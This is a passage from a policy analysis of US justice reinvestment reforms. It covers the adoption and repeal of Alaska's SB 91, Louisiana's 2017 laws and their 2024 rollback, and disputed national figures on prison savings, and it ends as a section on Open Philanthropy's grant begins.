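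In September 2017 the Department of Public Safety published figures showing that crime had risen in almost every category in 2016. Walker put SB 54 on the agenda of a special session. In October, 92 percent of the state Republican Party's leadership voted for full repeal of SB 91. Some of the law's early backers had also changed their minds. Senator Mia Costello, who had co-sponsored it, told the Anchorage Daily News that her neighbours were "just screaming that this isn't working" (*Alaska lawmakers who supported crime bill last year are now trying to*, 2017). In November the House passed its own version of SB 54 by 32 to 8, and the Senate accepted it.

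Legislators went further in 2018 and gave judges back some of their discretion over pretrial release. That year Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won the governor's race on a promise to repeal SB 91 completely.

Dunleavy's first attempt stalled in the House. In May 2019 the House passed its own measure, House Bill 49, by 24 to 14, and a committee of four Republicans and two Democrats from both chambers negotiated a tougher version. Alaska Native News gives the final votes as 18 to 0 in the Senate and 36 to 2 in the House, so the repeal had far broader support than the original law. Senator Mike Shower, one of the negotiators, told reporters that SB 91 was "wiped out", according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers say compromise crime bill repeals Senate Bill 91* (2019).

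Shower overstated it. Many criminal sentences and the bail rules went back to roughly what they were before 2016, and courts no longer had to use risk scores. But the state kept the new office that supervises people before trial, the alternatives to prison for breaking probation rules, and the added protections for victims. DiPietro and colleagues associated the alternatives with a 69 percent fall in the share of people imprisoned for such violations.

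The legislature has continued to raise penalties. In May 2026 it passed another broad crime bill, unanimously in the Senate and 39 to 1 in the House (Smith, 2026, *Alaska Legislature approves wide-ranging crime bill package*).

### The charge that outsiders wrote the law

Representative Lora Reinbold, a Republican who opposed SB 91 from the start, questioned Pew's influence over it. She had some grounds, since Pew had done the analysis and also hired Kent Dawson, one of the state's most respected lobbyists. Pew paid him $120,000 in 2016 to promote the bill and a separate change to voter registration. Gregory Razo, who chaired the commission, answered that Pew's lobbying had always matched the commission's own recommendations, and that if Pew had an agenda, it hadn't shown it to the members.

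The harshest attack was on a different outsider, Marc Levin of Right on Crime. Jeffrey Clayton ran the American Bail Coalition, which represents an industry that loses business when courts release people without bail. In *SB 91 catch-and-release catastrophe pushed by Texas crusader*, Clayton (2018) called Levin a snake oil salesman and warned Alaskans against "carpetbaggers" and "interlopers". Senator Shelley Hughes, an early supporter of SB 91, had turned against it by then. She said she had received false information, including a claim that Texas had made similar changes first.

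In *Misrepresentations about Alaska's SB 91*, published in the Juneau Empire, Levin replied that he had compared only the bill's sentencing changes and reinvestment with those in Texas, not its pretrial release rules. He accused the coalition of wanting government to prop up its industry.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alaska's Criminal Justice Reforms* (2016) credits Alaska's commission with writing the policies and describes Pew as the source of technical assistance. Folger and Sell (2016), two commission members from law enforcement, had also credited the commission before the bill passed, writing in *How to work smarter to prevent and address crime in Alaska* that "we've shown the Legislature how to get there".

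The record mostly supports the commission. Alaskans started the project, 13 local officials and advocates endorsed every recommendation, and legislators then rewrote several of them. But Alaska was more exposed to the charge of outside influence than North Carolina, where the state's own staff had supplied the baseline and a second estimate. Alaska's commission was a year old and relied on Pew for most of its numbers, while Pew was also paying a lobbyist. When the law became unpopular, its opponents could point to an outside organisation's role in both the analysis and the lobbying.

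### Three explanations for the reversal

Dunleavy and his allies argued that the policy had failed and that lighter penalties had raised crime, but the timing of the crime trends counts against this. Alaska's overall crime rate had been rising since 2010 and its property crime rate since 2011, according to Rosengart, and violent crime jumped between 2014 and 2015. DiPietro and colleagues found that reported property crime fell substantially after 2017, and robbery and serious assault after 2018, when much of SB 91 was still in force.

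This doesn't fully vindicate the law. Legislators had already toughened it by the end of 2017. Practitioners also told DiPietro and colleagues that police had become less likely to arrest people for minor property crimes and that victims may have reported fewer of them, which would make the later figures understate offending. Some provisions were hard to defend whatever the crime rate. A first conviction for a class C felony normally brought probation, while a less serious misdemeanour could bring 30 days in jail.

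Another explanation is that the law's benefits arrived too late. The lighter sentences began when Walker signed the bill, but the office supervising people before trial did not start work until 2017. According to Courthouse News, the state planned to spread the money for treatment and other services over six years and to raise it from future savings and half of the expected tax on marijuana. The commission had asked for the money upfront. It had also heard that waiting lists for treatment were long and that much of rural Alaska had little or no treatment available. The shortage mattered because supporters had defended ending jail for small thefts by arguing that many of the thieves were addicts who needed treatment. The order of events is well documented, but it is not known whether earlier treatment would have reduced crime or calmed voters.

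The third possibility is that the recession, the opioid crisis and budget cuts undermined the law. Representative Gabrielle LeDoux, who had led the bill through the House and later leaned towards repeal, said legislators had acted before they understood the recession and the opioid crisis. Between about 2014 and 2018 the Department of Law, which prosecutes crimes, lost a quarter of its funding. It lost more than 20 prosecutors in three years, and misdemeanour prosecutions fell by a third, so someone caught stealing in 2017 might have escaped prosecution under the old law too. The cuts may well have made crime worse, but they can't have started the rise, which began before them.

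DiPietro and colleagues concluded that they could not attribute the changes in Alaska to any one cause. The evidence that SB 91 caused the rise in crime is weak. There is strong evidence, however, that the state cut penalties before it expanded treatment. The budget crisis probably did damage in two ways. It led Republicans to vote for fewer prisoners, and it left the state with fewer prosecutors and little money for treatment.

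### Judgment before the results

The crime report that caused the uproar in September 2017 covered 2016, and SB 91 became law more than halfway through that year. When legislators amended the law that November, they could not yet have had crime figures for a full calendar year under it. Police data showed sharp falls in most categories of crime during the law's first six months, but criminologists said it was too early to tell whether the law had raised or lowered crime.

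The commission's main measure of success took even longer. State law required it to report how many prisoners returned to prison within three years of release (Alaska Statutes, *Annual report and recommendations*, 2019). For someone released on the day Walker signed SB 91, those three years ended on 11 July 2019, three days after Dunleavy signed the repeal. Results for everyone released in the law's first year could not have existed until mid-2020. By then the pandemic had suspended most jury trials and changed who was in prison.

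Figures showing a drop in the prison count were available almost at once, but they were evidence about cost, and the public was worried about safety. Coghill had told the House Finance Committee that SB 91 was about public safety, so its supporters had made a promise they could not check for years. Legislators acting on AI risk could face a longer wait, because a few years without a serious accident would be weak evidence that a law had prevented one.

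Costello told the Anchorage Daily News in October 2017 that "you have to weigh the data versus what you're hearing." She was hearing from constituents every time someone committed a crime in her district, but there was no data yet on whether SB 91 worked.

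## Louisiana: ten laws passed in 2017 and rolled back in 2024

Louisiana kept its justice reinvestment laws long enough to measure what happened under them. In June 2017 Governor John Bel Edwards, a Democrat, signed ten bills that a Republican legislature had passed. For the next six years the state published figures on prisoners, savings and returns to prison. In early 2024, under a Republican governor, the legislature took nine days to reverse the main provisions on parole and early release.

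### The task force and Pew's analysis

Louisiana had been through justice reinvestment once before. LaVigne and colleagues reported that the earlier round changed probation, parole and credits for good behaviour, and that the state expected it to reduce the prison population by about 1,100 people by 2024. Louisiana still had the highest imprisonment rate in the country.

In 2016 Louisiana also had a large budget gap. Democrats objected to locking up people for nonviolent crimes, and moderate Republicans thought the state could not keep paying for so many prisoners, according to television station KATC. Edwards proposed cutting corrections funding by $92 million.

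The legislature had created a Justice Reinvestment Task Force in 2015. The Louisiana Legislature (2016) passed a resolution telling state agencies to give the assistance providers data and staff expertise "promptly upon request". The task force had to meet at least six times and publish its findings. James LeBlanc, the corrections secretary, chaired it. The Louisiana Justice Reinvestment Task Force (2017) also listed the chief justice, a sheriff, a district attorney, a public defender and legislators among its members. The head of the Louisiana Family Forum, a conservative Christian group, had a seat too.

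As in Alaska, Pew supplied the data analysis. Pew says in a fact sheet that it also staffed the task force and assisted the governor, legislative leaders and the bills' sponsors (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2017).

Much of the analysis compared Louisiana with other states. Louisiana sent people to prison for nonviolent offences at 1.5 to 3 times the rate of neighbours with similar crime rates. It would have spent about $49 million less a year if its imprisonment rate had matched that of Oklahoma, the second-highest state, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Louisiana criminal justice reforms* (2018). Edwards and LeBlanc set what they called the "modest goal" of no longer having the highest imprisonment rate. Legislators could support that goal without agreeing on how many people belonged in prison.

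### Bargaining and the ten laws

The task force made 27 recommendations in March 2017. Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Eyes Overhaul Of Its Criminal Justice System* reports that one was to sort felonies into classes, each with a clear range of sentences, which supporters said would end wide disparities. The sponsors then bargained with prosecutors and others, and the final package was smaller. The felony classes were left for another task force to study.

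The forecast savings shrank as well. The conservative group FreedomWorks, in FreedomWorks' *Support the Louisiana Justice Reinvestment Task Force Recommendations*, put the original package at nearly $305 million, with $154 million to reinvest. The final version promised $262 million over ten years and a 10 percent cut in the prison population, but the share for reinvestment rose from about half to 70 percent, or $184 million. These were the main changes, as set out in Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana Justice Reinvestment Package* (2017):

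- People convicted of nonviolent crimes could seek parole (release by decision of a board) after a quarter of their sentence. They could leave on "good time", the credit for good behaviour, after 35 percent.
- Theft became a felony at $1,000, and sentences for drug crimes depended more on the weight of the drugs.
- Minimum sentences for second and third felonies fell.
- Most probation terms for nonviolent crimes could last no more than three years, and people could shorten them by keeping to the rules.
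- The state had to calculate its savings every year and spend 70 percent of them on alternatives to prison, services for victims and programmes to reduce reoffending.

The other laws dealt with matters such as court debts, work licences, food benefits and parole for people given life sentences as juveniles.

The House passed the parole and probation bill with 75 votes (Louisiana Legislature, *SB 139 by Martiny*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) called the package the one major achievement that Edwards and Republican leaders shared in a session of feuds over taxes, the budget and Confederate monuments.

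### Fewer prisoners, then the pandemic

These figures come from the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026). Prison counts are for 31 December and include state prisoners in local jails.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State prisoners | 35,759 | 31,524 | 26,377 | 28,093 | 29,142 |
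| Of these, for nonviolent crimes | 19,644 | 12,161 | 8,878 | 10,199 | 10,826 |
| People on probation or parole | 71,528 | 55,661 | 44,977 | 43,617 | 44,202 |
| Average caseload per officer | 140 | 115 | 91 | 91 | 95 |

By the end of 2019, before the pandemic, the prison population had fallen by 12 percent, more than the 10 percent the laws were expected to achieve over a decade. The laws probably caused much of this decline, although the number of prisoners had been falling since 2012. The population fell by about 4,500 more in 2020, in large part because courts closed. It then rose by about 1,700 in the two years after 2021, while the 2017 laws were still in force.

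The recorded number of nonviolent prisoners fell even more, but part of that drop may come from a change in how prisoners were classified. The department's count of violent prisoners rose by more than 3,000 between 2016 and 2018, while admissions for violent crimes rose only slightly.

### How the state counted its savings

The department compares the number of prisoners at the end of each later month with the number in October 2017. It adjusts the difference for vacant beds, the pandemic and savings it has already recorded. Then it multiplies the result by the daily rate the state pays sheriffs to hold a prisoner, which was $26.39 in the 2024 budget year.

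This produced $12.2 million of new savings in the 2018 budget year, $17.8 million in 2019, $5.3 million in 2020, $2.1 million in 2021 and $0.4 million in 2022, or about $37.8 million altogether. The figure that became famous was $152.7 million. A bed that empties in 2018 and stays empty saves money in 2019 too, so the state counts each year's new savings again in every later year:

(12.2 × 5) + (17.8 × 4) + (5.3 × 3) + (2.1 × 2) + 0.4 = 152.7

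The larger figure is a fair estimate of five years' savings, and the smaller one shows how much less the state was spending per year by the end of that period. Both are based on actual prisoner counts, so they are more reliable than the averted costs that Texas and Alaska reported relative to forecasts. Neither figure separates the effect of the laws from other causes of the decline in prisoners. In the 2023 budget year, as the prison population rose, the formula gave a loss of $2.3 million.

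The Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative Challenges and Impact* (2024) shows that the state reinvested the required 70 percent of its savings through the 2022 budget year, or about $107 million of $152.7 million. The corrections department received $70.8 million, juvenile justice $18.3 million and victims' services $17.7 million. An earlier audit had found the savings overstated by only 0.5 percent. But the corrections department had not set any measures of whether the programmes it funded worked.

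Sheriffs had financial reasons to be unhappy. About half of Louisiana's state prisoners are held in local jails, and the state pays sheriffs for each one. Those payments fell from $185.8 million in the 2013 budget year to $131.5 million in 2023, and the reinvested savings did not always reach the jails.

### Repeat offending and crime

The department measures how many released prisoners return after a new felony conviction or after losing their probation or parole. Of those released in 2016, 35.6 percent returned within three years. The figure for 2019 releases, the latest available when the legislature met in 2024, was 30.3 percent. It has since risen to 34.3 percent for people released in 2021. Court closures during the pandemic probably lowered the 2019 figure, so the pandemic may account for most of the apparent improvement.

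The auditor used a broader measure that also counted returns to community supervision. By this measure, 26.4 percent of releases since October 2017 had ended in a return, compared with 40.3 percent of releases in the five years before. That comparison favors the new laws because the earlier group had up to ten years to return and the later group had about half that. But 38.5 percent of people released in the 2018 budget year returned within five years, compared with 34 to 35 percent for the five previous years. The auditor suggested that the 2018 group was released before the new services were ready.

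People released early under the new good-time rules did not seem to return more often than others. This was an estimate, because the department's database did not record which good-time law applied to each past release.

The auditor reached no conclusion about crime, because court records were too incomplete to show how the laws had affected lower-level offending and the pandemic had disrupted everything else. Louisiana still had far better evidence than Alaska. It supported the limited claim that the state held fewer people and spent less on holding them, with no clear change in how many reoffended.

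Officials' opinions of the changes differed by job. In the auditor's 2023 survey, 22 of 24 district attorneys considered the sentencing changes bad for Louisiana, while 20 of 26 public defenders considered them good. Sheriffs were split. The survey covers only those who replied, but it suggests that the 2017 negotiations produced agreement on the text of the bills without persuading prosecutors.

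### The special session of 2024

In 2017, Jeff Landry, then the Republican attorney general, called the package a "reckless approach," according to Axios' *Jeff Landry looks to reverse criminal justice reforms in Louisiana* (2024). He ran for governor in 2023 with advertisements featuring crime victims. Weeks after taking office in January 2024, he called the legislature into a special session on crime.

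Most of the rollback came from two bills by Representative Debbie Villio, a Republican. One abolished parole for crimes committed from 1 August 2024, with narrow exceptions such as people serving life for crimes they committed as juveniles. The other cut good time so that prisoners must serve at least 85 percent of their sentence. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 10* (2024) also ended the credits that let people shorten their probation or parole.

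These changes went well beyond restoring the old law, as Finn reported in *Governor’s crime plan would make La. prison system more strict* while the bills were pending. The table shows how much of a sentence people had to serve before becoming eligible. The figures for violent crimes under the 2017 laws apply to people with no earlier conviction for a violent or sex crime.

| Route out of prison | Before 2017 | 2017 laws | Crimes from August 2024 |
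|---|---|---|---|
| Good time, nonviolent crime | 40% | 35% | 85% |
| Good time, violent crime | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Parole, second nonviolent felony | 33% | 25% | No parole |
| Parole, violent crime | 75% | 65% | No parole |

People convicted of a first violent crime went back to the 2016 rule for good time. Good time changed most for people convicted of nonviolent crimes. Someone in that group with a ten-year sentence who could have left after three and a half years must now serve eight and a half.

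Landry opened the session by saying that the justice system had "lost its balance", with too much concern for criminals and too little for victims and the public (Alford and Jacobs, *Reversal of criminal justice policy begins*). His allies pointed to the surge in violent crime during the pandemic, but crime was already falling by the time the session met, according to Axios' *Louisiana eliminates parole and reduces "good time" early release* (2024). The argument about victims also left out the millions of dollars that the 2017 laws had sent to victims, though a grant for housing or counselling doesn't satisfy a family that wants the offender to stay in prison.

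Opponents based their arguments on cost and evidence. Groups on the left and right used the same official report, which the auditor had published on 14 February, days before the session. Right on Crime, the conservative group that had supported Alaska's reform, urged legislators to consider "both the successes and areas that need improvement", according to the magazine Reason. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union said Landry's proposals were not based on evidence.

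Villio told the Times-Picayune that "this legislation will not ramp up prison population and costs". Legislators had little information to check this claim against. Sarah Omojola of the Vera Institute of Justice said they approved the bills before their own staff had worked out the full cost. Vera had worked on justice reinvestment itself, so it was not a neutral critic, but the contrast with North Carolina's itemised fiscal note is still sharp.

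The legislature left the reinvestment law in place. The corrections department still calculates savings each year and issued its latest report in May 2026.

### Prisoners and spending since the rollback

The number of state prisoners rose by about 8 percent in Landry's first two years, according to *Louisiana's tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more* (Webster and Maldonado, 2026). State officials attribute much of the resulting cost to longer sentences, less parole and smaller credits (*Louisiana corrections spending balloons amid longer sentences*, Business Report, January 2026).

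The new parole and good-time rules can explain only part of this growth so far. They apply to crimes committed since August 2024, and most people sentenced under them would still be in prison under the old rules. The population was already growing by more than 800 a year before Landry took office, and it grew by 1,049 in 2024. The parole board had a faster effect, releasing 342 people in 2023 and 120 in 2024. Another law Landry signed gave much of the board's power to a computerised risk score.

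For the budget year starting in July 2026, Landry asked for $798 million for corrections, $82 million more than the year before. The request included 688 more beds at Angola, the state's largest prison, and $17 million to raise the daily rate the state pays sheriffs to house its prisoners. That rate would have gone up even if the prison population had been stable. A department spokesperson blamed the previous administration for cutting beds and staff.

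The Crime and Justice Institute, one of the two JRI assistance providers, forecast that the good-time law would double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. A rough calculation gives a smaller increase, with the population eventually reaching about 45,000, some 60 percent above its level at the end of 2023. This assumes that admissions and sentences stay as they were in 2023 and that everyone leaves at the earliest good-time date, so that nonviolent prisoners stay 2.4 times as long (85 ÷ 35) and violent ones 1.13 times as long (85 ÷ 75). Prosecutors and judges might also respond with shorter sentences. One public defender told the auditor that they sought longer terms after 2017 to offset earlier release.

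The legislature has started to make exceptions. In 2026 it voted to restore medical parole for very ill prisoners. It also passed a bill that lets prisoners take 90 days off their sentences if they earn an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification. *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off* (Bell, 2026) reports that the bill is now law. Representative Mandie Landry, a Democrat unrelated to the governor, said corrections officials had asked her to sponsor the bill.

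### Whether the coalition of 2017 defended its laws

Joe Marino, a lead negotiator of the 2017 package, warned that the new bills would leave the state worse off than before 2017, but Marino had left the legislature and become a judge. Representative Beryl Amedee, who had voted for the parole and probation bill in 2017, was still in the legislature. In a statement for the Louisiana Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative legislators, Amedee thanked Landry for calling the session and backed its first bills. The statement came a day before the House took up parole and good time, so it doesn't show what Amedee thought of those changes. Democrats in both chambers challenged the bills, but Republicans had supermajorities and met little resistance on most of them.

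By 2022, two years before Landry took office, the 2017 agreement depended on the governor's veto. Villio, who entered the legislature in 2020, had taken no part in the task force or the bargaining. In 2022 she got a bill through both chambers to limit parole for some felonies, and Edwards vetoed it as a rollback of the 2017 laws, according to LSU Reveille's *With GOP in charge, Louisiana House moves to almost completely eliminate parole*. So a majority was ready to retreat from those laws while the official savings were still growing.

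This makes the 2017 votes somewhat weaker evidence of trust between the parties. With a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature, almost any law needed support from both, according to News From The States' *Louisiana special session on crime*. Pew gave the two sides shared figures and a list of policies to bargain over, which helped when they had to agree. Once one party could govern alone, it did not need the figures.

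Trust in the process seems not to have spread beyond the people who took part in it, and many of those who made the decisions in 2024 had not taken part. Good results did not win over the newcomers, partly because the clearest result was financial. A budget crisis had made prison spending urgent for Republicans in 2016. By 2024 they were responding to voters worried about violent crime, and the auditor had no finding on that subject.

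## The national record: prison populations, savings and the cost of the help

Forty-four states, including North Carolina, Alaska and Louisiana, have taken part in the Justice Reinvestment Initiative. Several organisations have tried to total the programme's national results, and their figures for savings range from $1.1 billion to $4.6 billion. Nearly all of them ran the programme, paid for it or measured it under a federal grant. Sabol and Baumann, who declared no such ties, concluded in 2019 that the programme had helped speed up sentencing reform, but they found no peer-reviewed evidence that it had reduced prison populations, costs or crime.

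### What counts as a saving

Suppose a state spends $100 million a year on prisons and expects to spend $120 million a year in five years. It passes a law that analysts think will hold the figure to $105 million, so the projected saving is $15 million a year. Five years later the state is spending $110 million. It has averted $10 million of cost, but its prison budget has still risen by $10 million. If the $120 million forecast was too high, the state may not have averted anything.

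Even when the number of prisoners really falls, states save less than people tend to assume. Sabol and Baumann report that about three-quarters of prison spending goes on fixed costs such as salaries and debt, and they cite an estimate that holding one fewer prisoner saves only about a fifth of the average cost per prisoner. A state saves the rest only when it closes all or part of a prison and cuts staff.

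### The Urban Institute's reports of 2014 and 2016

The Urban Institute wrote two national assessments with BJA funding. The assistance providers supplied many of the forecasts and commented on the second report before it came out.

LaVigne and colleagues studied 17 states that passed justice reinvestment laws between January 2010 and July 2013. They reviewed documents, interviewed more than 100 people and collected each state's forecasts. If every forecast came true, the states would save up to $4.6 billion over periods of 4 to 11 years. About $1.9 billion of this would be saved on running prisons and $1.7 billion on building them. The remaining $1 billion came from Georgia, Kentucky and Oregon, whose forecasts did not separate the two. Some states had already budgeted for new prisons, while others had no firm estimate of what building would cost.

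It was too early to check most of these forecasts, since only eight states' laws had been in force for a year. LaVigne and colleagues reported that the prison population had fallen in all eight states. But they cited a finding that Kentucky's decline came from the parole board approving more releases, not from the new law.

*Reforming Sentencing and Corrections Policy* (Harvell, Welsh-Loveman and colleagues, 2016) extended the analysis to 28 states, 24 of which had passed a law. By September 2016, 12 states had reported savings or averted costs totaling $1.1 billion. South Carolina and Georgia accounted for about two-thirds of that total. The table compares forecasts with results in seven states.

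| State and year of law | Forecast savings | Reported by September 2016 | Change in prisoners, from the year before the law to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2011 | $875 million | None | +9.3% |
| Ohio, 2011 | $578 million | None | −0.4% |
| North Carolina, 2011 | $560 million | $165 million | −5.8% |
| Kentucky, 2011 | $422 million | $56 million | +5.9% |
| Oregon, 2013 | $326 million | $18 million | +2.6% |
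| Georgia, 2012 | $264 million | $264 million | −3.6% |
| South Carolina, 2010 | $241 million | $491 million | −9.8% (to 2014) |

Arkansas and Ohio accounted for almost a third of the $4.6 billion forecast, but neither had reported any savings. Arkansas tightened parole after a parolee became a suspect in a 2013 murder, and its prison population rose by 18 percent between 2011 and 2015. Most states' forecasts still had years to run, so low reported savings in 2016 don't mean a state had failed. Georgia's reported savings match its forecast exactly, which suggests that officials counted all the forecast savings as achieved once the prison population was lower than projected.

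The amount a state reinvested had little to do with how much it saved. South Carolina reported the most savings and no reinvestment, while Oregon reported saving $18 million but had invested $98 million. Across all the states, legislatures had invested about $450 million, 40 percent of it when they passed their justice reinvestment laws, before there were any savings.

Harvell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the savings figures were weak, writing that "most savings are actually averted costs", which an agency can't spend on something else. Prison departments also had a reason not to look for savings, because the legislature might respond by cutting their budgets. In an overcrowded system, even a large fall in the number of prisoners may not allow any prison to close. Alabama's prisons held nearly twice as many people as they were built for, so the state would have had to release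 almost half of them before it could realistically consider closing a prison.

### How far prison populations fell

In 15 of the 18 states with usable forecasts, the prison population in 2015 was lower than the baseline projection. This was the Urban Institute's main evidence that the programme worked. But only seven of the 18 did as well as forecast under their new laws. Nine of the 19 states with at least two years of results held more prisoners than before they passed their laws.

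The size of the reduction across the 18 states depends heavily on whether it is measured against the forecast or the starting population. Together the states held about 409,000 prisoners in the year before each passed its law. Baseline projections for 2015 came to about 430,000, and the actual number was about 400,000. That was 7.1 percent below the forecast but only 2.3 percent below the starting population, so more than two-thirds of the apparent reduction was forecast growth that did not happen. Oklahoma had no usable forecast, and its prison population grew by 3,413. With Oklahoma included, the drop from the starting population is 1.4 percent.

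The results therefore depend mostly on the baseline projections, and Sabol and Baumann found no sign that the Urban Institute had tested their accuracy. Austin and colleagues had argued in 2013 that forecasters assumed faster growth in admissions than states had recently seen. Some forecasts are known to have been too high, including North Carolina's first one. But some states may also have limited growth that would otherwise have happened. Comparing the actual prison population with an old forecast can't distinguish between these two explanations.

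### The evaluation Pew commissioned

When the Pew Charitable Trusts stopped working on adult prisons in 2020, its evaluation staff hired outside experts to review the project. Pew's own staff wrote the published summary, with help from the project's director. Pew reported that the reviewers considered its help key to passing reforms in the 36 states and its influence on the national debate "decisive".

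The summary gives the fullest account of the cost. Pew had spent $90 million and the federal government $132 million, or about $6 million for each state that changed its adult system. This money also paid for national research, work on juvenile justice and help carrying out new laws. States projected savings of at least $2.1 billion from adult prisons and more than $300 million from juvenile systems, or about $11 in projected savings for every dollar spent.

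States had also closed 40 adult and eight juvenile facilities. Closures are better evidence of actual cuts because they remove staff and running costs. However, North Carolina closed some of its prisons partly because it was sending people to county jails.

The reviewers also thought the project should have involved state justice agency staff more deeply, since they have to make a law work from day to day. They advised preparing oversight bodies to answer criticism before there are results to show, which is when Alaska's reform lost its support.

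### Why the totals differ

The CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative States* (2026) gives the most recent total, $3.2 billion in savings and averted costs, citing reports from participating states.

| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | LaVigne and colleagues | Forecasts for 17 states over 4 to 11 years, including prisons they would not have to build |
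| $1.1 billion | Harvell and colleagues | Savings and averted costs that 12 states had reported by September 2016 |
| At least $2.1 billion | Pew Charitable Trusts | States' forecasts for adult prisons |
| $3.2 billion | CSG Justice Center | Savings and averted costs that states had reported |

Although the second report covered more states, the total fell from $4.6 billion to $1.1 billion because the second report used reported results instead of forecasts. Pew's total is harder to reconcile with the others. The forecasts that Harvell and colleagues listed in 2016 add up to about $6.6 billion, so Pew probably used a narrower definition or counted fewer states.

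None of these totals measures how much state prison budgets fell, and all of them are small beside those budgets. States spent $66.4 billion on corrections in 2021, according to CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative (Fact Sheet)*, so $3.2 billion over more than a decade is less than 5 percent of a single year's spending. Sabol and Baumann add that corrections made up only 2.4 percent of all state spending in 2016, down from 3 percent in 2000. Prison costs were never the main strain on state budgets, though raising them was a good way to get both parties to negotiate.

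### Comparing participating states with others

A better test is whether prison populations fell more in states that joined than in states that stayed out. Austin and his co-authors made this comparison for the programme's early years. The biggest falls were in New York, New Jersey, Michigan and California, which they classed as outside the programme.

Sabol and Baumann extended the comparison to 2016 and got a similar result. Both groups had small declines, but the decline was larger in the states outside the programme, mostly because of California, which the US Supreme Court had ordered in 2011 to reduce its prison population. Even without California, the non-participating states had faster declines. Sabol and Baumann also found that the prison population had started to fall before the state joined in 18 of 35 participating states.

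Defenders of the programme can argue that states asked for help because their prisons were growing quickly, so they had a harder task. Sabol and Baumann doubted this because the early participants included states with both slower and faster growth than average. The comparison is still weak, because states chose whether to join and it isn't always clear which group a state belongs in. Michigan, for example, is on Sabol and Baumann's own list of states that entered the programme in 2010 and 2011. Also, 44 states have now taken part, which leaves very few to compare them with.

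William Rhodes and colleagues tried to get around this problem by making comparisons within each state. Their study, which Sabol and Baumann describe, was unpublished. It used individual prison records and a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the group the law targets) − (change in a similar group it does not target)

The target group was people whose crimes were among the least serious, as measured by the sentences they served. The comparison group was people in the next category of seriousness. Suppose that after a reform, yearly admissions fall from 1,000 to 800 in the target group and from 1,000 to 950 in the comparison group. The reform's estimated effect is (−200) − (−50) = −150 admissions, and the other 50 are attributed to a trend that would have happened anyway.

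In preliminary results for five states, Rhodes and colleagues found that the programme had reduced imprisonment in some but not in others. Their design is the most convincing anyone has applied to the programme, because it does not rely on an old forecast or on a state that resembles Texas. It could still give wrong results if a reform also changed how courts treated the comparison group, for instance if prosecutors responded by bringing more serious charges.

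### Crime and reoffending

BJA's agreement with the Urban Institute called for an assessment of which strategies did the most to improve public safety. Harvell and colleagues' 2016 report listed crime rates and three-year reoffending rates among the programme's core measures but, as Sabol and Baumann pointed out, gave no figures for either. By then the earliest participants had five or six years of results.

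There is some evidence on individual policies, mostly from the programme's own partners. Harvell and colleagues cite studies suggesting that compulsory supervision after prison helped cut reoffending in Kentucky by 30 percent, and that Missouri did not harm public safety when it shortened probation and parole for people who followed the rules.

The national claims are much weaker. CSG Justice Center's *New Analysis Shows Major Reductions in Crime and Recidivism* reports that crime fell by an average of 38 percent in the 44 participating states between 2008 and 2023, and reoffending by 10 percent. It acknowledges that it is "difficult to attribute outcomes to any single policy change". Attribution is even harder than that suggests, because the analysis has no comparison group and an average over 44 of the 50 states is close to a national average. The analysis also starts in 2008 for every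 state, although by the Center's own list Massachusetts did not change its laws until 2018 and Tennessee until 2021. The figures do show that crime did not rise over the period as a whole, which is useful evidence against the charge that the reforms caused a lasting national crime wave.

### Open Philanthropy's estimate of $29 per prison year

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made the only detailed public estimate of what the technical assistance achieved. It also funds work on AI risk. In July 2014 it agreed to a two-year, $3 million grant to Pew's public safety performance project, with money from its partner foundation Good Ventures. Karnofsky (2014), in *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, wrote that one aim of the grant was to learn how to fund policy work. Pew also got the right to review what the funder published about the project, which gave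 it some influence over the public account.

Open Philanthropy's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017) reproduces the original calculation. Pew and BJA had spent at most $25 million on helping states develop policy since 2006. By the end of 2013 they had worked on 29 reforms in 27 states, which held 780,000 prisoners at their peak in 2010. The average forecast was that a reform would cut the prison population by 11 percent. Open Philanthropy assumed that the forecasts were right and that the effects would last ten years:

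780,000 prisoners × 11% = 85,800 fewer prisoners at any one time

85,800 × 10 years = 858,000 fewer years spent in prison

$25,000,000 ÷ 858,000 = about $29 per prison year averted

The calculation also gave the help all the credit, as if none of the 29 reforms would have passed without it.

### Would states have acted anyway?

That last assumption is almost certainly too generous. Between 2000 and 2016 every state passed at least one law of the kind the programme promoted, according to Sabol and Baumann, and most participating states had done so before they joined. States had to show evidence of earlier reform to take part, so it is hard to know how much further the help took them. New York and New Jersey cut their prison populations without the programme's help.

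However, Sabol and Baumann thought states passed reforms faster once the programme was under way. With an outside team and a working group, a legislature that would otherwise have changed the sentence for one drug offence might pass a package of ten policies. Pew's reviewers heard that the data and the process had won over sceptics, though people who have spent a year in a working group are likely to think it mattered. Even with the help, four of the states that had taken part by 2016 had not passed a law.

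The true share of the credit is unknown, but this table shows how much it matters by changing the assumptions in the 2014 estimate. The 7 percent comes from the gap between actual and forecast prison populations in 2015, and the other changes are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Cost per prison year averted |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $29 |
| Prison populations fall by 7%, not 11% | $46 |
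| Effects last 5 years, not 10 | $58 |
| The help gets a quarter of the credit | $117 |
| All three changes together | $366 |

North Carolina was paying $41 a day, or about $15,000 a year, for each person it imprisoned for breaking probation rules. If the state saves a fifth of that by having one fewer prisoner, it saves about $3,000 a year. The technical assistance would therefore have saved several times what it cost, even with all three changes.

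Counting the whole $222 million that Pew and the federal government spent, instead of $25 million, raises the last figure in the table to about $3,250, roughly what the state saves. This overstates the cost, since the larger sum also paid for work in more states and for much else. Still, the help was a clear bargain only if it changed what a fair number of states did. And a prison year averted benefits the public only if crime does not rise as a result.

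### Why Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant

By 2017 the funder could see how Pew had used its money. It revised the estimate in four steps:

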